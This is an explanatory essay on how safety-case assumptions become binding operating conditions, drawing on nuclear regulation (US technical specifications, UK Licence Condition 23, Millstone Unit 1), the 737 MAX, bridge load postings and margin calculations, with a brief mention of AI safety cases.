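# Turning safety case assumptions into binding operating conditions, in regulated industries and for AI

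## Safety cases, their assumptions and binding conditions

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Organisations that run nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft write them, often because a regulator will not let the system operate without one. Each safety case relies on assumptions that it does not prove, such as that the cooling water will stay below a certain temperature or that a trained operator will be on duty. Regulated industries turn some of these assumptions into operating conditions. An operating condition is a rule, binding on a named party, that keeps an assumption true during operation.

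AI developers have also begun to write safety cases, which depend on assumptions about who will use a model, with which tools and behind which safeguards. It is not obvious that a usage policy, a contract or a regulation can make these assumptions binding, as a licence does for a reactor's temperature limit.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, expect a safety case to support its claims with arguments and evidence. One sample claim in their guide, *Safety cases*, is that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and anticipated faults. The evidence might be calculations, experimental results or operating records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a finished case is structured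 like a tree, with one broad claim at the top and test reports at the bottom.

The tree and its evidence support a conditional statement, "if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ all hold, the system is safe enough". *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) uses a definition from a British defence standard that is also conditional, in which the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A reader can conclude that the system is safe enough only by adding that the assumptions do hold. If one fails, the system may still be safe because there may be margin to spare, but the argument no longer covers it, and nobody can cite the safety case as a reason to keep operating.

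Extra conditions also make a claim easier to support. Authors who cannot show that a system is safe everywhere can often show that it is safe in some settings, and they can keep adding conditions until the claim is useless. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, gives the extreme example "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

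### Writing an assumption down

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s, is a diagram format for such arguments. Claims appear as rectangles called goals, evidence as circles called solutions, and reasoning as parallelograms called strategies. An assumption is an oval marked with the letter A, joined by a line with a hollow arrowhead to the goal or strategy that needs it. SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In one of the standard's examples, the strategy is to argue that engineers have eliminated every hazard, and the oval next to it reads "All credible hazards have been identified". An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it joins, so much of the argument can depend on a single assumption near the top.

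Another SCSC example has a goal that the system fails less than once in a million years, assuming it has no common-mode failures, meaning single causes that disable several parts together. Suppose the system fails only if two channels both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the channels are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a flood that disables both channels, the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the goal allows, even though the test data on each channel is still correct.

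GSN has another element, called context, which links a phrase in the argument to detail kept elsewhere. The claim "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant" has three context elements, for the design of the press, its operation and the plant. Graydon found that the distinction between context, which is meant to explain terms, and assumptions, which the argument depends on, is less clear in use. A context element that points to a system's definition could mean that the system as operated matches the definition, or it could merely identify which system the argument is about, or it could direct the reader to a document for further details. On the first reading, it is a premise that somebody has to check. Graydon looks at a published argument for an insulin pump in which the design documentation appears as context. That reference leads to a separate argument that patients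 are unlikely to alter the pump, partly because they are generally considered responsible people. This is an assumption about behaviour, but a reader who searched the main diagram for ovals marked A would miss it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still describes the meaning of GSN's elements as largely informal.

Neither element makes anything true. SCSC states that the notation only documents an argument that somebody asserts. One example of a mistaken assumption is in Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX, which was a certification document rather than a full safety case but depended on assumptions in the same way. The assessment covered MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily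 recognise an unwanted input of this kind and counter it at once. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the test reproduced the movement of the tail surface without the sensor fault that might cause it. The simulator pilots therefore never faced the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings that came with a real fault. On the two flights that crashed, killing 346 people, and on an earlier flight with the same fault, the crews' responses differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

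Boeing had written its assumption down, used it across all its models and kept it consistent with the regulations, but it was wrong for this failure. It is also unclear whether a binding rule would have made the assumption hold. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, stressing that pilots should switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight. Data from the second crash were consistent with the crew switching it off and later back on while struggling with an aircraft that was still badly out of balance. The NTSB asked for changes to cockpit design, procedures and training where needed, so that safety would depend less on pilots doing exactly what the manufacturer expected.

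Written assumptions don't help people who never see them. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan with 14 people on board. The review that followed, which ONR excerpts for its inspectors, found that operators at the Nimrod's base did not know the original safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at the contractor's offices, gave full access to it. An assumption can also be true when its author signs the safety case and become false later, so *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes software monitors that detect violated assumptions while a system runs.

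### What assumptions are about

Most of the assumptions that matter for operation fall under one of five subjects.

- Starting state: analysts studying an accident in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, take it that only one plutonium canister is inside when the trouble begins.
- Environment: the designers of a reactor's cooling system take it that river water arrives below a certain temperature.
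- Available equipment: the analysis of a lost water supply counts on four emergency pumps being ready to start.
- Human action: the crew of an airliner will notice a runaway control surface and correct it immediately.
- Frequency or duration of use: an estimate of the yearly risk from dropped loads takes it that a crane makes ten lifts a year. At a hundred lifts the yearly risk is ten times higher, though no single lift has become more dangerous.

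ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* gives task frequencies and durations as its example of assumptions that a rule should capture, perhaps because they are easy to overlook when doing one more job in a month is nothing unusual for a crew.

Sorting assumptions by subject shows who, if anyone, can keep each one true. Plant staff can count canisters and crane lifts, and they can test pumps. They can't control the temperature of a river, so a rule about water temperature has to require the operator to do something, such as reduce power, when the river warms up. A rule can require training and minimum staffing, but it can't guarantee that people will react as assumed, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Some assumptions fit none of the five subjects. For example, "All credible hazards have been identified" concerns the quality of the analysis, and nobody on shift can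 do anything to keep it true. Operating conditions can therefore protect only some of a safety case's assumptions.

### The five parts of an operating condition

According to the 2022 guide to operational limits from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, the purpose of such rules is to ensure that the assumptions of the safety analysis "remain applicable to the operating conditions". Licence Condition 23 serves this purpose at British nuclear sites, and technical specifications serve it at American reactors. To serve it anywhere, a rule needs a stated limit, a duty holder, a check, a response to breach and a controlled way to change it.

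The limit has to be definite enough that people can agree on whether someone has broken it, so ONR discourages words like "approximately". The duty holder is the person or organisation legally obliged to meet the condition, which at a British nuclear site is the licensee. The check is a scheduled test or reading. The IAEA recommends one for every limit. Without it, the first sign of a breach may be an accident. The response to breach sets out what the duty holder must do next and how quickly, for example repair a pump within a day or begin shutting down. The duty holder may also be punished, but a fine does not bring the plant back within the limits its safety case covers. Limits need to change as equipment ages and knowledge improves, and somebody has to redo the supporting analysis each time. Otherwise the rule and the safety case will no longer match, even though each still looks sound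 on its own.

A weight limit on a bridge has all five parts, though some are much stronger than others. An engineer first designs the bridge for expected traffic, and later a calculation called a load rating gives the weight it can safely carry in its present state. The assumption is that nothing heavier will cross. In the United States the limit is a load posting, which federal regulations, as reproduced in the online eCFR, define as regulatory signs showing the maximum vehicle load the bridge may safely carry. In this example, the sign reads 15 tons.

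The duty holders are the driver, who must obey the sign, and a public authority, which must put it up. According to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) primer *Bridge Load Rating and Posting*, the authority may be a state or a local agency, depending on the agreements between them.

The bridge example is weaker when it comes to checking compliance. The primer describes an inspection every two years, and the federal rule in eCFR's *Inspection procedures* requires a report on each bridge's condition and deficiencies. An inspector who finds corrosion learns whether 15 tons is still the right limit, but not whether a 20-ton truck crossed last night. FHWA acknowledges that agencies rely on drivers' compliance to protect some 60,000 weight-restricted bridges. The response to a breach is also weak, because making a driver pay for repairs, where that happens, does not protect people who were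 on the bridge when it was damaged.

Changes are controlled much more tightly. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Emergency On-System Bridge Load Posting* describes what happens when a bridge suddenly needs a lower load limit. The district office telephones the department's Bridge Division and identifies the deficiencies that justify a restriction. The division works out the limit with the district and can authorise it verbally for up to 60 days, after which it prepares a letter for its director to sign. Even this quick procedure requires a reason for the new limit and a person who is responsible for it.

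### Requirements, instructions and advice

Three other things can look like operating conditions. One is the design requirement, a property that engineers build in before anyone uses the system. The thickness of the bridge's girders is a design requirement, and no driver can breach it. For the same reason, ONR sees no need for an operating rule where the plant physically cannot exceed the limit. A built-in feature that can wear out or come off also needs an operating condition. In SCSC's example of an industrial press, the safety cage around the drive belts is part of the design, but "do not run the press without the cage" is an operating condition, which is needed as long as someone can remove the cage.

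An operating instruction describes how to do a task. In ONR's glovebox example, the maximum number of plutonium cans inside is an operating rule, and the procedure for moving cans in and out is an instruction. The two need to stay separate because a worker can follow every step of a badly written procedure, end up with too many cans, and notice the error only by checking the number of cans against the limit. Keeping them separate also lets managers improve the procedure without reopening the safety case, as long as the limit doesn't change.

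Advice is not binding, but it can be hard to tell apart from rules because official bodies publish so much of it in the same format. FHWA's questions and answers on its bridge inspection standards include a notice that, apart from the laws cited, the contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The IAEA uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even a "shall" does not by itself bind a plant operator, because the agency's standards are not legally binding on its member states. A government must first write them into national law or a licence.

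## Choosing which assumptions become binding

A large safety case contains more assumptions than control room staff could keep track of, so somebody has to decide which ones the operator must obey. One option is to make the whole safety case binding. Another is to put part of it in the licence and leave the rest under weaker controls. British nuclear regulators take a third approach, in which every limit in the safety case binds the operator but some get far more attention than others.

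### Binding the whole safety case

The United States still has a nuclear rule of the first kind. Anyone applying to run a reactor submits a safety analysis report, the nearest American equivalent of a safety case, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it should survive. In December 1968, US regulators decided that each licence would also contain technical specifications derived from this report. Some licences had none, and the rule, *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats such a licence as including "the entire safety analysis report as technical specifications".

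This binds the operator to everything the analysts assumed, but also to much that does not need to be binding. A safety analysis report contains descriptions and background as well as limits, and a licensee cannot change its technical specifications without the regulator's prior approval. Read literally, the clause would make a licensee apply for a licence amendment before replacing a pump with a different model if the report described the old one. The clause seems workable as a default that pushes licensees to propose a proper list, but much less workable as a way to run a plant for decades.

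Offshore oil and gas regulators also bind operators to the safety case as a whole, but the duty concerns conduct. Britain's offshore safety case regulations require the operator of an installation to follow the procedures and arrangements in its current safety case that may affect health and safety. Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulations make it an offence to act contrary to the safety case in force for a facility. These duties are narrower than the 1968 clause because an operator can't follow or disobey a mere description of equipment, such as a pump.

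They may also miss an assumption that is buried in a calculation. Suppose the analysts estimated collision risk by assuming that a supply boat visits twice a week, but the safety case contains no arrangement for limiting visits. It is hard to say which procedure a third visit in a week would breach under the British wording. The Australian wording arguably covers more, because a third visit conflicts with the safety case even if no procedure limits visits.

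### Selecting a part: US technical specifications

The regulators who wrote the 1968 rule wanted a selective list. They expected applicants to identify the items directly related to keeping the physical barriers that contain radioactivity intact, according to an explanation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, later quoted in the Federal Register (1995). But the rule included no test for what belonged on the list, and it let the regulator add any further specifications it found appropriate. From 1969 onwards, the specifications included essentially every other NRC requirement on operating a reactor. By 1979, Portland General Electric had to request a licence change to reorganise the staff running its Trojan plant in Oregon (*License Change Application 55*, 1979).

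An early attempt to limit the list of binding conditions also involved Trojan. The utility wanted to store more spent fuel in the plant's pool, and NRC's *Initial Decision* dealt with the licence amendment this required. The State of Oregon challenged that decision before an NRC appeal board. It wanted more of the conditions for using the pool written down as requirements, because state officials did not think an informal understanding with the utility was enough. In 1979 the appeal board held that technical specifications are only for conditions needed to prevent an abnormal event that would immediately threaten public health and safety. The Commission let this stand. According to the transcript of NRC's *Affirmation Session* (1979), three commissioners opposed a review and two would have reviewed part of the case.

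Much depends on the word "immediately". A missing emergency pump passes the test, because the plant would be without it if an accident happened that night. A late laboratory test on a metal sample probably doesn't, even if the result matters a great deal over 20 years. Lawyers could argue from the principle in the Trojan test, but engineers could not use it to work out which of the hundreds of numbers in a safety analysis report would pass.

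In 1982 the NRC proposed splitting the specifications into two tiers. The upper tier would stay in the licence, and any change to it would need prior approval. Licensees could change most of the lower tier themselves, within set conditions, and the NRC would review the changes afterwards. The agency shelved the plan, partly because its staff had trouble defining what belonged in each tier. An NRC task group and an industry committee then each worked out criteria. The NRC published three criteria in 1987, added a fourth in 1993 and put all four into the rule in 1995.

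By that time the NRC had concluded that long lists were bad for safety. It wrote in the Federal Register that applications to amend licences had risen several-fold since 1969, and that the volume of specifications had distracted both its staff and licensees from the more important ones. It called the result an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety". Each limiting condition also comes with a prescribed response, so a fault in an unimportant item can force operators to change power or shut down. The NRC expected shorter lists to reduce these disturbances.

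One member of the public found it odd that an industry which claims to quantify nuclear risk could not quantify the adverse effect of long lists, and commented, "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable, the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The NRC admitted that its ability to measure the effect was limited and went ahead anyway. The commenter had a point, because the growth in amendment applications is only evidence of more paperwork, and the NRC gave no count of errors or accidents that shorter lists would have prevented. Still, it is plausible that operators pay less attention to each rule when there are many more of them, and the unnecessary shutdowns are a reason to shorten the lists even if that is wrong.

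### The four criteria

A limiting condition for operation is the lowest equipment capability or performance at which a reactor may run without remedial action. An item needs one if it meets any of the following criteria.

- Criterion 1: instruments that detect a significant abnormal deterioration of the vessel and pipes holding the reactor's coolant, and show it in the control room.
- Criterion 2: an initial condition of an accident analysis, meaning a value such as a temperature, a design feature or an operating restriction that the analysts take as their starting point, where the accident breaks or threatens a barrier against radioactive release.
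- Criterion 3: equipment on the main path to success in such an accident, meaning that the analysts count on it to limit the damage.
- Criterion 4: equipment that has proved significant to public health and safety, either in operating experience or in a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different combinations of failures are.

Criterion 2 turns assumptions into rules most directly. Suppose analysts are calculating what happens after a large pipe breaks inside the building that surrounds a reactor, and they start from the assumption that the cooling water is at 30°C. A heat exchanger removes heat roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between its hot side and the cooling water. If the hot side is at 80°C and the water is at 35°C instead of 30°C, the difference falls from 50 degrees to 45. The heat exchanger then removes about 10% less heat, and pressure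 in the building rises higher than the analysts calculated. The building is one of the barriers against a release, so the 30°C starting point meets Criterion 2. If the water gets warmer than that, the licensee has to shut down or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit. A forecast of the plant's electricity sales might use the same temperature, but that use would not require a limiting condition, because no barrier depends on the forecast.

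Criteria 2 and 3 can only select from what the accident analysts thought of, so Criterion 4 is there partly to catch what they missed. The NRC pointed out that risk assessments of individual plants had found weaknesses that the standard accident analyses did not fully recognise. It named four systems that qualified, including the one that removes leftover heat after shutdown. One industry commenter argued that Criterion 4 went beyond the legal standard of adequate protection, and another wanted to delete the reference to operating experience as subjective. The Commission kept the reference, reasoning that not every risk model captures everything that operators have learned.

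The criteria do not apply to safety limits, which stay in the specifications regardless. The Code of Federal Regulations also exempts holders of licences issued before August 1995 from having to propose changes to meet the criteria. Two similar reactors can therefore have different binding lists, depending on whether their owners chose to convert their specifications.

### What happens to the assumptions left out

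An item that meets none of the criteria can move to a document the licensee controls, usually the safety analysis report. One commenter on the 1995 rule worried that this would weaken enforcement and make licensees less careful. The Commission replied that licensees must still operate as their reports describe, and that 10 CFR 50.59 governs any departure. At the time, 10 CFR 50.59 let a licensee change what the report described without asking the NRC if a written evaluation showed that the change raised no new safety question that the NRC would have to review.

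The same commenter objected that the public would lose its say. The Commission answered that moving an item out of the specifications requires a licence amendment, in which the public can take part, but this does not guarantee the public a say in later changes to the item.

This was the issue in a dispute at the Perry plant in Ohio, where an amendment moved the timetable for withdrawing metal test samples from the reactor vessel out of the specifications and into the safety analysis report. A citizens' group objected that it would no longer get notice of changes to the timetable or a chance to ask for a hearing. The utility and the NRC staff replied, in the language of the Trojan test, that the timetable had nothing to do with an immediate threat. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1995), a licensing board sided with the citizens, reasoning that a change to the timetable was important enough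 for a hearing because the regulations still required NRC approval of it. The utility petitioned the Commission to review the ruling, which led to NRC's *Order* (1996).

In 2026, NRC's *Issuance of Amendment No. 208* shortened Perry's specifications further. It replaced the reactor vessel's pressure and temperature limit curves, and the limits on how fast operators may heat and cool the vessel, with references to a separate report. In such an arrangement, the specification still requires operators to stay within limits, but the numbers are in another document.

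Part 53, a newer set of rules under which companies can license commercial nuclear plants, drops the four criteria. Under *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the licensee classifies the plant's equipment, then writes limiting conditions and surveillance requirements for each safety-related item. The important decision therefore comes earlier, when engineers classify the equipment. Part 53 has no direct counterpart to Criterion 2, but the specifications must also include limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems, and any operating limit whose violation could cause a required safety function to fail. A maximum cooling-water temperature would probably be one such operating limit.

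The bigger change may be to the kind of equipment that Criterion 4 covers. Part 53 has a category for items that are not safety-related but still matter for safety. The licensee must set up control measures for these items, such as naming who can authorise a change to the plant's configuration, and the rule separates these measures from the technical specifications. This resembles the two tiers that the NRC proposed in 1982, but equipment classification now provides the dividing line that the staff could not find then.

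### Binding every limit and grading them: Licence Condition 23

On British nuclear sites, the conditions and limits identified in the safety case become binding without a separate selection step. Licence Condition 23, which ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* reproduces in full, requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and the safety case must identify "the conditions and limits necessary in the interests of safety". These are the operating rules, and the licensee must make sure that operations comply with them at all times. "Operation" here includes maintenance, testing and storing radioactive waste as well as running a reactor.

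In guidance reissued in May 2026, ONR tells its inspectors that the condition applies to every limit in the safety case, explicit or implicit, whatever the licensee calls it. The guidance also corrects a belief that ONR is unlikely to prosecute over a limit that lacks the formal label. Whatever the label, ONR looks at how serious the hazard was, how far the licensee lost control and how much it was to blame.

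An explicit limit is stated outright, such as "no more than one container in the glovebox". A limit is implicit if, for example, a dropped-load estimate assumes ten crane lifts a year but nobody told the crew to stop at ten. ONR's six types of operating rule include one for implicit limits, "capturing underlying assumptions", alongside more familiar types such as temperature limits, minimum equipment and the settings at which automatic protection starts.

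The weakness of this approach is that a crew cannot comply with a limit that nobody has noticed. ONR could decide after an accident that ten lifts had been an operating rule, which would help with enforcement but would not prevent the accident. Someone still has to search the safety case for the numbers its conclusion depends on. Licence Condition 23 makes the licensee responsible for that search, so the licensee cannot excuse a breach by saying that the limit was not on the list.

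Making every limit binding would bring back the American problem if all the rules had equal standing. ONR reduces the number of rules a little by encouraging licensees to replace several similar limits with one that covers them all, and by telling inspectors to challenge rules that serve commercial targets. Beyond that, it relies on licensees to grade their rules. They choose their own categories, and ONR suggests weighing how much harm could follow from a breach, how directly the breach would lead to it, which layer of protection the rule supports and how much control operators have over the matter. Criterion 2 includes no test of directness. As written, it covers an initial condition however little the result of the accident analysis depends on it.

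ONR's glovebox example shows that a limit's grade depends on more than the size of the danger. Suppose analysts can show that four plutonium canisters in a glovebox are safe, but cannot show it for five, and the work needs only one. ONR would set the limit for normal work at one canister, require safety measures that prevent more than two, and set the safety limit at four. The limit of one would typically be in the top grade, because it stops a mistake early and is fully under the workers' control. The limit of four is closest to a disaster but may have a lower grade, because the glovebox would get near it only after other protection had failed.

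The grade also affects where a rule appears. ONR would like licensees to collect the top-category rules in a single document that control room staff know thoroughly. Lower-category rules go into operating instructions, and ONR warns that they can easily get lost in the paperwork when a licensee builds a facility in phases. The top document can look much like an American list, and British nuclear power plants have generally adopted the technical specifications format.

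Britain and America differ in the status they give everything else. A lower-category limit in Britain is still an operating rule, and operating outside it breaches a licence condition. The American equivalent is in a report, and the legal question is whether the licensee changed something without the right evaluation. ONR does not have to approve every British operating rule. Nobody may alter an approved rule without ONR's agreement, but licensees manage changes to the others through their own procedures.

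### Millstone Unit 1

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, but the heat declines hour by hour. During refueling, workers move some or all of the fuel into a pool of water. The longer they wait after shutdown, the less heat the pool's cooling system has to remove. The safety analysis report for Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, included the waiting times.

NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) describes the two cases the report covered. The normal case was an offload of about a third of the fuel after 150 hours of decay, which the pool's own heat exchangers could handle. The other case, which the company's documents called "emergency" and "abnormal", was an offload of the full core after 250 hours. It also required the shutdown cooling system, which normally serves the reactor.

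In practice, full offloads were routine and crews did not wait. Between August 1974 and April 1991, they began moving a full core before 250 hours in ten refuelling outages, and before 150 hours in seven of those. In another outage, they began a partial offload before 150 hours. During most of these outages, the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's heat exchangers were designed to remove. Operators removed the rest by connecting the shutdown cooling system, and from 1980 to 1991 they did so without a written procedure. The pool never exceeded its design temperature, and the NRC found no actual safety consequences. The margin had come from equipment that the analysts had counted on for the "emergency" case, but nobody had analysed this use of it for the shorter waits.

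The company had good opportunities to notice. When it applied in 1988 to store more fuel in the pool, its analysts modelled a partial offload at 150 hours and a full one at 250. Nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether the crews waited that long. Someone raised the question in June 1992, and the company reported the problem in October 1993, but described a hypothetical case and left out the dates of the seven outages with the earliest starts. The NRC at first considered the matter too minor for a formal citation.

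It became a public issue in August 1995, when George Galatis and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC, alleging that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years (Taylor, 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*). A month earlier, the company had asked the NRC to add refuelling controls to the plant's technical specifications and to accept full offloads as normal. The petitioners wanted the NRC to refuse, but its staff checked the cooling calculations, held a public meeting near the plant and granted the company's request the next day.

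In 1999 the NRC cited the company for the early starts under the change rule, which allowed a licensee to depart from the safety analysis report without prior approval only after writing an evaluation. The report described offloads that began after 150 and 250 hours, so starting sooner was a change, and the company had no evaluation to support it. The violation was the missing evaluation rather than the early start itself. If engineers had analysed a start at 120 hours, for example, and found no new safety question requiring NRC review, the company could have gone ahead without prior approval. A decay time in the technical specifications would have been much firmer, because the company would have needed an amendment to shorten it.

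The NRC treated the words "abnormal" and "emergency" differently from the 250 hours, although they described the same full offload. It accepted that the words could imply full offloads would be less frequent than partial ones, but could not conclude that the company had made a specific commitment about frequency. The agency's own conduct counted against a stricter reading. The company had told NRC staff in June 1988 that it routinely removed the full core. The NRC had accepted the plant's design for doing so, and it encouraged full offloads generally to reduce risk during shutdown.

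This reading seems reasonable in law, but it shows how an assumption can be lost even when everyone can see it. Most people who read that a procedure is for emergencies would expect it to be rare. But "rare" is not a number, so nobody could identify the outage in which the company went over the limit. To check the 250 hours, an inspector needs only the time of shutdown and the time the first fuel moved.

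The NRC did not fine the company for any of these violations. Most were more than five years old, too old for a penalty. The NRC also considered that the company had already paid a $2.1 million penalty in 1997 for wider failings at Millstone, kept all three reactors there shut for about two years, and replaced nearly all of its management.

Other plants had the same problem as Millstone. In a survey of refuelling at all 110 US reactors, the NRC (1996) found that 15 units at nine sites, including Millstone Unit 1, had to change either their licensing documents or their practices so that they matched. This is not a count of proven breaches, because the reviewers had treated words such as "normal" and "abnormal" as clues to how often a plant could unload its full core. The agency later decided against enforcement at any plant over routine full offloads as such.

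The survey also found a problem closer to the early starts at Millstone. At "a number of plants", which the NRC did not list, procedures did little to ensure that crews respected the assumptions in the design. The NRC's example was the waiting time before moving fuel. Some of these licensees responded by writing the assumption into their crews' procedures.

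## Turning an assumption into a measurable limit

An inspector could check the 250-hour wait at Millstone Unit 1 because the analysts had written down a number. Most assumptions take more work to turn into a number. Analysts have to find the point at which harm becomes possible, then set the working limit far enough below it to allow for slow equipment, inaccurate instruments and human reaction time.

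### From the safety limit to the normal limit

The calculation starts from the safety limit, the value beyond which a protective barrier could fail. IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* recommends setting safety limits cautiously enough that passing a single one does not lead to unacceptable consequences. A safety limit is therefore the most extreme value the analysts can justify, which may be well short of the value at which anything breaks. If a reactor passes one, the IAEA still expects operators to shut it down and restart it only after an evaluation and an approval.

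By the time a gauge shows that a plant has reached a safety limit, the operator has no time left to act. Plants therefore also need a lower setting at which automatic protection starts, a limit for normal operation below that, and usually an alarm below both.

Suppose a tank of hot liquid has a safety limit of 100°C. In the worst fault the analysts consider, the liquid heats up by 2°C a minute and the protection system needs three minutes to stop the rise, so the liquid gets 6°C hotter after the protection starts. The thermometer may read 2°C too low, and its reading may drift down by another 1°C before the next calibration. The protection has to start at a reading no higher than 100 − 6 − 2 − 1 = 91°C.

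Operators would rather correct smaller disturbances themselves, without setting off the protection. If these disturbances heat the liquid by 1°C a minute and the operators need four minutes to respond, the limit for normal operation is set at 87°C. An alarm at 83°C gives them another four minutes to act before the temperature reaches that limit. The tank normally runs at 80°C or below, so that ordinary fluctuations don't keep triggering the alarm.

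The tank runs 20°C below its safety limit, and part of that gap allows for the thermometer's error and drift. A thermometer with half the error and half the drift would let the owner raise every setting by 1.5°C.

The normal limit also determines where the fault analysis starts. ONR expects the fault calculations to show that protection can cope with a fault that begins at the edge of normal operation. In the tank, a reading of 87°C can mean a true temperature of 90°C, so the analysts must start their calculation at 90°C. If they started at 87°C, a crew could obey the rule and still be outside the safety case without anyone knowing.

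To prevent this, ONR wants margins that cover random error, drift and the time between measurements. That time can be long, because ONR accepts that checking once a shift may in practice count as complying with a rule "at all times". If a store can warm by half a degree an hour and is checked every eight hours, it needs another 4°C of margin. Averaging can hide a similar gap, as the temperature readings at Millstone Unit 2 show. Stores for old nuclear waste need especially large margins because years may pass between inspections.

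However, too large a margin can also make a plant less safe. If the protection setting is too close to normal operation, the plant will shut down needlessly, and each shutdown disturbs the equipment and adds to the operators' workload. ONR asks for the largest reasonably practicable margin below the safety limit, but it also wants licensees to consider whether a stricter limit would create new risks.

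### One, two and four canisters

The glovebox limits follow the same logic, but they count canisters, so they can only be whole numbers. The danger is criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which can start if too much plutonium comes together and can give people nearby a lethal dose of radiation. ONR's limits are one canister in normal work, two as the design limit that safety measures must enforce, and four as the safety limit. Nobody has demonstrated that five canisters would be harmless, although they might be.

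The normal limit depends on the job as well as the physics. If the job required two canisters side by side, the limit would have to rise and the margin would shrink.

With a temperature, there is room for an alarm and a protection setting above the normal range. Canisters come in whole numbers, so there is no room for a setting between one and two, and ONR's diagram for faults of this kind puts the setting of the safety measure at the normal limit itself. For example, a scale could lock the entry port as soon as one canister is inside. If a worker gets a second one in before the lock closes, the crew has breached the rule for normal work, but the glovebox is still within its design limit. If the lock fails completely, a third and a fourth canister are still within what the analysts have shown to be safe, and reaching five would take four more than the rule allows.

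Now suppose the analysts can show that two canisters are safe but cannot show it for three. The normal limit can stay at one, but the design limit and the safety limit are now both two. The first extra canister uses up the whole margin, and the second takes the glovebox beyond what the analysis covers. ONR does not rule out the work, but the safety case must show that enough layers of protection remain.

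Limiting a second quantity could add another layer of protection. Water and some other materials, known as moderators, slow neutrons, which makes a chain reaction easier to start. If the plutonium and the moderator each have their own limit, and the analysis shows that breaching either one alone is safe, an accident requires two independent mistakes. ONR wants both limits set at the level of normal operation, so that staff respond to the first mistake before a second occurs.

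### Tests for a sound rule

A rule can be bad even when the number behind it is correct. One example is this draft for a nuclear waste store: "Operators should ventilate the store as necessary to keep it at approximately normal temperature, allowing for the heat output and moisture of the packages." It does badly on all six tests below, which come from ONR's guidance to inspectors.

- A limit and not an instruction: under the draft, a crew could run the fans all day, as told, and still have an overheated store.
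- Measurable: nobody on shift can read the heat output of a sealed package. The rule should use quantities that operators understand and can readily measure.
- Unambiguous: two inspectors could look at the same thermometer and disagree about "approximately normal".
- Simple: the draft makes operators weigh up three quantities at once.
- Practicable: nothing in the draft indicates whether the fans can cool the store in time. The safety case should contain evidence that people and equipment can respond as the rule requires, within the time available.
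- Robust to error: the draft has no margin for a faulty or drifting thermometer.

A better version would be "The air temperature at the north sensor must not exceed 38°C", if the analysts need the true temperature to stay below 40°C and the sensor may read 2°C low. The instructions for running the fans go in a separate document.

A simple limit gives the licensee less flexibility, as ONR's own example shows. Whether a glovebox is safe from criticality may depend on the mass, enrichment and arrangement of the nuclear material, the moderator, and any surrounding material that reflects neutrons back. ONR would replace a rule about all of these with one that allows a single container of a stated type. This rule has to be safe for the worst container of that type, so it also forbids two nearly empty ones that might be safe together. But anyone can check compliance by looking into the glovebox.

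Operators also need to know how each limit was derived. The IAEA recommends a written justification for every limit, available in places such as the control room. Without one, a later manager who wants to raise the limit from 38°C to 39°C cannot tell whether the extra degree is spare capacity or an allowance for thermometer error.

### Stand-ins for quantities nobody can read

Sometimes the quantity that matters is not measured directly. Reactor fuel sits inside metal tubes called cladding, which fail if they get too hot, but operators do not have a thermometer on every tube. The IAEA's illustration uses coolant temperature as a stand-in. The safety analysis establishes how the two temperatures relate, and the protection system acts at a coolant temperature low enough to keep the cladding below its safety limit.

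Coolant temperature is a reliable stand-in for cladding temperature only while the relationship between them holds. The cladding is hotter than the coolant by an amount that depends on how much heat the fuel produces and how readily the coolant carries it away. Suppose the difference is normally 20°C. If the coolant slows down and carries heat away half as readily, the difference doubles to 40°C, and the cladding is 20°C hotter even though the coolant temperature reading hasn't changed. A limit on coolant temperature therefore needs to be combined with other limits. The IAEA's list of typical protection settings includes coolant flow and several measures of reactor power.

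ONR calls these stand-ins surrogate parameters and expects the safety case to define unambiguously how each one relates to the quantity it represents. If operators have to do a calculation to check compliance, ONR prefers tables or validated software to manual arithmetic, and wants evidence that operators can finish the calculation in time.

The 250 hours at Millstone Unit 1 were a stand-in too, for the heat still coming from the fuel.

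### Calculating an aircraft maintenance interval

Time is also the limiting quantity for parts that can fail unnoticed. An aircraft might have a backup valve that the crew needs only if the main valve fails. If the backup sticks while the main valve still works, the aircraft may fly for months with the fault undetected. The safety assessment has to assume that someone will find the fault within a certain time, and a scheduled check keeps that assumption true.

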